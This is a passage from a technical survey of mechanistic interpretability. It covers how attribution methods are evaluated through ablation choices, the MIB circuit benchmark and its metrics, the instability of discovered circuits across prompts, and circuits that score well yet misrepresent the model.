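Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar problem with induction heads. Their figures imply that the paths including longer phrases explained about 76% of the effect on text where induction helps, but only about 46% on text where it helps to copy any earlier word. One of the heads also raises the probability of words that have already appeared, whether or not the preceding words match, which they call parroting. Adding the paths for parroting increased the share explained on the full dataset from 55.2% to 73.5%.

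They warn that a good score on one set of texts may not carry over to others, because paths that contribute nothing or cancel out on the first set may matter elsewhere. Proving a hypothesis this way would require testing every possible input. A good average can also hide large errors on a few inputs, so when rare failures matter, they suggest looking at the largest unexplained effect rather than the average.

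## How are attributions tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Nearly every claim that one attribution method beats another depends on an intervention. Researchers use the method to rank a model's components, replace the lowest-ranked ones, and check whether the model gives the same answer. Jantsch and colleagues, for example, tested their component scores by switching parts off and on, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared theirs with exact patches. A faulty replacement can therefore make a correct attribution score badly.

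### What to put in a component's place

Suppose a component adds its output directly to the logit of "is". It outputs 6 when the subject is singular and 4 when it is plural, and both are equally common. On a prompt with a singular subject, the four usual replacements give these results:

| Replacement | Value | Drop in logit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | What if the component wrote nothing? |
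| Average over many prompts | 5 | 1 | What if its output held no information about this prompt? |
| Value from a random prompt | 6 or 4 | 0 or 2 | What if its output came from some other prompt? |
| Value from a matched prompt with a plural subject | 4 | 2 | What if it had registered a plural subject? |

All of these drops are correct, and zero ablation gives the largest one mainly because the component adds about 5 on every prompt, whatever the subject. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) generalizes this by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

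This component acts directly on the logit, so replacing its output can't disturb anything else. In a real network, later layers also read the replacement value and may react to it abnormally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The average, 5, is also a value this component never outputs, and a later neuron that is silent at both 4 and 6 might fire at 5.

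A value patched in from another prompt is always one that the component can produce, but it can conflict with the activations of other components. For instance, it may encode a plural subject while a second component still encodes a singular one. If the other prompt is chosen at random, the patch also introduces unrelated information. A matched prompt avoids most of that, but the patch then misses the effect of whatever the two prompts have in common.

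Two less common replacements are token embeddings with random noise added and, in optimal ablation, a constant trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible.

The choice of replacement values affects the results. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one. The area under the ROC curve for finding backup name movers was 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with random samples and 0.75 with averages. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used matched prompts to find circuits that complete Python documentation. When averages replaced everything outside the circuits, the circuits in two models got no answers right, but one circuit in a third model still got 92% right.

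### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that grades all methods with the same prompts and replacements. Its circuit track has four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt, and the benchmark uses the model's activations on that counterfactual as replacements because the model really produces them.

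A method first scores every connection in the model. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on in ten steps up to 100%, and replaces the rest. At each size it computes

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the counterfactual's answer, and "empty" means that everything has its counterfactual value. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model.

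The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and computes two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it rewards finding components that push the output towards the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so it penalises a circuit for doing either better or worse than the model.

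Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve indirect object identification with a circuit they had specified in advance. For this model, they could check directly whether a method gave high scores to the right connections.

Information Flow Routes, which uses no counterfactual input, did much worse than the leading methods on CMD. These are some of the results, with the area under the ROC curve for the known circuit in the last column:

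| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Llama, indirect objects | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, harder science questions | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching with averages | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with matched prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
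| EAP-IG with matched prompts | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Information Flow Routes beat the random ranking in nine of the eleven combinations of model and task, but by 0.03 or less in three of those nine.

The benchmark favours methods that use its prompt pairs. The two attribution patching rows differ only in the replacement, and switching from averages to matched prompts cut the distance for GPT-2 from 0.28 to 0.03. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because methods that use matched prompts search under nearly the same conditions as the test. But the lack of matched prompts can't explain all of the gap. On indirect objects in Llama, attribution patching scored 0.04 even with averages, while Information Flow Routes scored 0.84. Information Flow Routes probably also does worse here because it ignores which answer is in question, which was also a problem when it ranked tokens.

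In tests on one small model, the advantage of matched prompts disappeared when the reference was a known circuit. Information Flow Routes tied with EAP-IG, and attribution patching did slightly better with averages than with matched prompts. Exact patching of single connections scored 0.28, worse than chance, perhaps because the team ran it on fewer examples to save compute.

Models with known circuits may also be unusually easy to analyse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from written programs, which researchers use for similar tests. In 99 of them, the effect of a component never depended on the state of the others. (The benchmark's own model was trained, not compiled, so it may behave more like an ordinary one.)

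The fixed pairs also determine which behavior a circuit explains. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), the benchmark's multiple-choice counterfactuals change option labels, for example from letters to numbers, so the circuits mostly contain connections that match labels. A method that traced Llama's scientific reasoning could therefore score poorly on a science question.

### Learning the ranking

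By October 2025, the best entry on the benchmark's leaderboard was the ensemble in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which combined a trained mask with several versions of attribution patching. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

Their method trains a ranking directly, using interventions. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step does the following:

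1. Pick a random prompt pair and a random number k of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher values for higher scores.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, mixing each component's output with its counterfactual value. A mask value of 0.8 keeps 80% of the output and takes 20% from the other prompt.
4. Use a backward pass to adjust the scores so that the model favours the original answer more strongly.

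Because k changes at every step, the scores have to work for small circuits as well as large ones. Training took 500 steps for whole components and 5,000 for connections, with one backward pass per step.

The first step is close to an ordinary gradient method. Write d for the difference between a component's output and its counterfactual value, and g for the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output. If there are N components and t = k/N, every mask value is t at the start, and the first update is proportional to

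t(1 − t) × (d·g − average of d·g over all components)

This is input times gradient, measured against the other prompt and centred by subtracting the average. If three components have products of 3, 1 and −1, the centred values are 2, 0 and −2. The second component's score stays at zero even though it helps, because the method learns only how the components rank. The gradient comes from a run in which every component is partly replaced, not from the original run. The first step of plain gradient descent, averaged over all values of k, gives a centred form of Integrated Gradients that puts most weight on the middle of the path.

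After that, the mask values differ, so each new gradient measures how much a component helps when the lower-ranked ones are mostly replaced. A single backward pass on the original prompt can't measure this. The rankings differed from those of weaker gradient methods mainly for MLP blocks, and hardly at all for attention heads.

The winning score also shows a problem with the metric. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit difference was, on average over sizes, 5.6 times the model's own, so their CMD must be at least 4.6, far worse than a random ranking. The method was trained to make the logit difference as large as possible, so this isn't a training failure. But the score is evidence that the method found the most helpful parts of the model, not that the circuits reproduce what the model does.

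Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves identify two faults in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a huge value at one circuit size can hide a failure at another. The area also depends mostly on large circuits. Seven of the ten sizes are 10% or smaller, but together account for only a tenth of the area. The range from 50% to 100% accounts for half, and a random ranking gets about 0.25 from that range alone.

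A proposed metric called compactness counts how often a circuit still ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one, and gives equal weight to each doubling of circuit size. By this measure, Matryoshka Attribution and Integrated Gradients are much closer, and which one does better depends on the type of component. Compactness still uses the same prompt pairs, so it doesn't help methods that work without them.

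### How much do exact effects vary?

Even exact patching gives different results on different prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and for attribution patching it often exceeded the mean.

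This is no objection to using patching to explain a single run, because each patch gives the exact effect of that replacement on that prompt. It becomes a problem when researchers average the effects and treat the average as a fixed property of the connection. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times and used a gradient-based method to search for a circuit each time. On average, two of these circuits shared only 56% of the connections found in either.

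Changing the search settings mattered even more. On the task of completing a range of years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit and a more typical one had under 9% of their connections in common, although the answers of both differed from the model's on about 20% of prompts. The low overlap is partly due to size, since the circuits had 10 and 28 connections and could have overlapped by at most 36%. On indirect object identification, the answers of every circuit in the comparison differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, so those results show instability among circuits that matched the model poorly.

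The results also depend on the choice of contrast prompts. *CircuitSteer* (2026) replaced the contrast prompts for a toxicity task with unrelated web text. The connections found with the two sets of prompts overlapped by only 7%, although the circuits still steered the model similarly. For sycophancy, where the original prompts were multiple-choice questions, the search failed completely with unrelated text. Noising and denoising also disagree more as the two prompts become less alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.996 for verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where one word changes, but only 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

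*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of counterfactual in protein models that detect repeated sequences. It found that the choice of counterfactual affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes when researchers resample the prompts, alter the search settings or vary the replacement. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the versions found on resampled prompts overlap by more than 80% on average. Averaging effects over more prompts reduces noise but can blend several mechanisms into one.

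Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that better scoring removes some of the instability. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. Their method uses conductance, which multiplies each small change by the gradient at that point and adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises by 3 while the slope is 2, then by 1 while the slope is 0. Conductance gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, which is how much the output rises, while EAP-IG gives 4 × 1 = 4. Across fresh samples, circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. The gain may be small elsewhere, because Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that the two formulas strongly agreed on the benchmark.

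Wu and colleagues also found that the worst faithfulness scores on individual prompts in their data mostly came from dividing by small numbers. Suppose switching from the counterfactual to the original prompt changes the model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's output by 0.21. The ratio of the circuit's change to the model's is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2.

They do not think better scoring can remove the dependence on wording. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

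Low overlap doesn't prove that the model is doing something different, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. As a check, the team trained small models to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

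They also found that many evaluations inflate scores by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, not just the connections that the search selected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Circuits that pass the test and still mislead

A high average score can hide failures on the cases that most need explaining. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. When averages replaced the activations outside Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with GPT-2 small on more than 99% of the prompts that the model got right. It gave the model's answer on only 15.2% of the prompts that the model got wrong. Using values from three-name prompts instead of averages raised that agreement to 40.6% but lowered faithfulness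 to 0.644.

The mistakes that the circuit failed to reproduce came at least partly from heads outside it. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 selected combinations of head and position, the share of errors reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the model's correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The original circuit usually chose the right name when GPT-2 chose the wrong one, so it was poorly suited to explaining those errors.

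A circuit can also score higher on faithfulness than another but do worse on new prompts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size, scoring each by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. They then measured how often each circuit gave the expected answer on new prompts, which for most tasks was the model's own answer. Among circuits found by four standard search methods, the one with the better score did worse on new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs.

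The replacement made a large difference too. On edited versions of the published circuit for the year task, the score gave the wrong choice in 4.4% of pairs when removed parts were replaced with values from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros. Geng and colleagues blame "context distortion", in which the remaining parts receive inputs they would never get in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong choice in 96 of 100 selected cases, which supports this explanation. But their check on new prompts also used values from other prompts as replacements, which favors scores that do the same.

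The risk is greater when the search for a circuit optimises the same measure that the test uses. A 2026 critique examined pruning, which trains a mask to find the smallest circuit that still does a task, in small models whose weights were mostly zero. These models complete "when Rita went home," with "she". The critique applied pruning to an invented task, in which the circuit had to write "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Pruning found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The circuit for the real pronoun task had about 10 nodes.

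The circuits for real tasks were easy to interpret but sometimes misrepresented the full model. In one circuit, a head that attends to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over the sentence. Some nodes tracked gender in the circuit but not in the model. Normalisation helps explain how so few nodes can perform a task. Removing most of the network shrinks the residual stream, so dividing by its size at the end amplifies the small contributions that remain. Holding the divisors at their original values led to much larger circuits.

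One proposed remedy is to remove random subsets of the parts outside a circuit instead of all of them at once. Suppose two outside parts add 3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both changes nothing, so a search can discard the pair and keep a small circuit that looks perfect. Removing only one changes the logit by 3 and exposes the omission. A stricter version lets an adversary choose the most damaging subset. The adversary needs limits, such as using the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it can break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise.

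Scores from one forward and one backward pass can't exploit an ablation in this way, because computing them involves no ablation. But tuning a method against ablation tests, as with the gate weights in Layer-wise Target Propagation, can bring the problem back.
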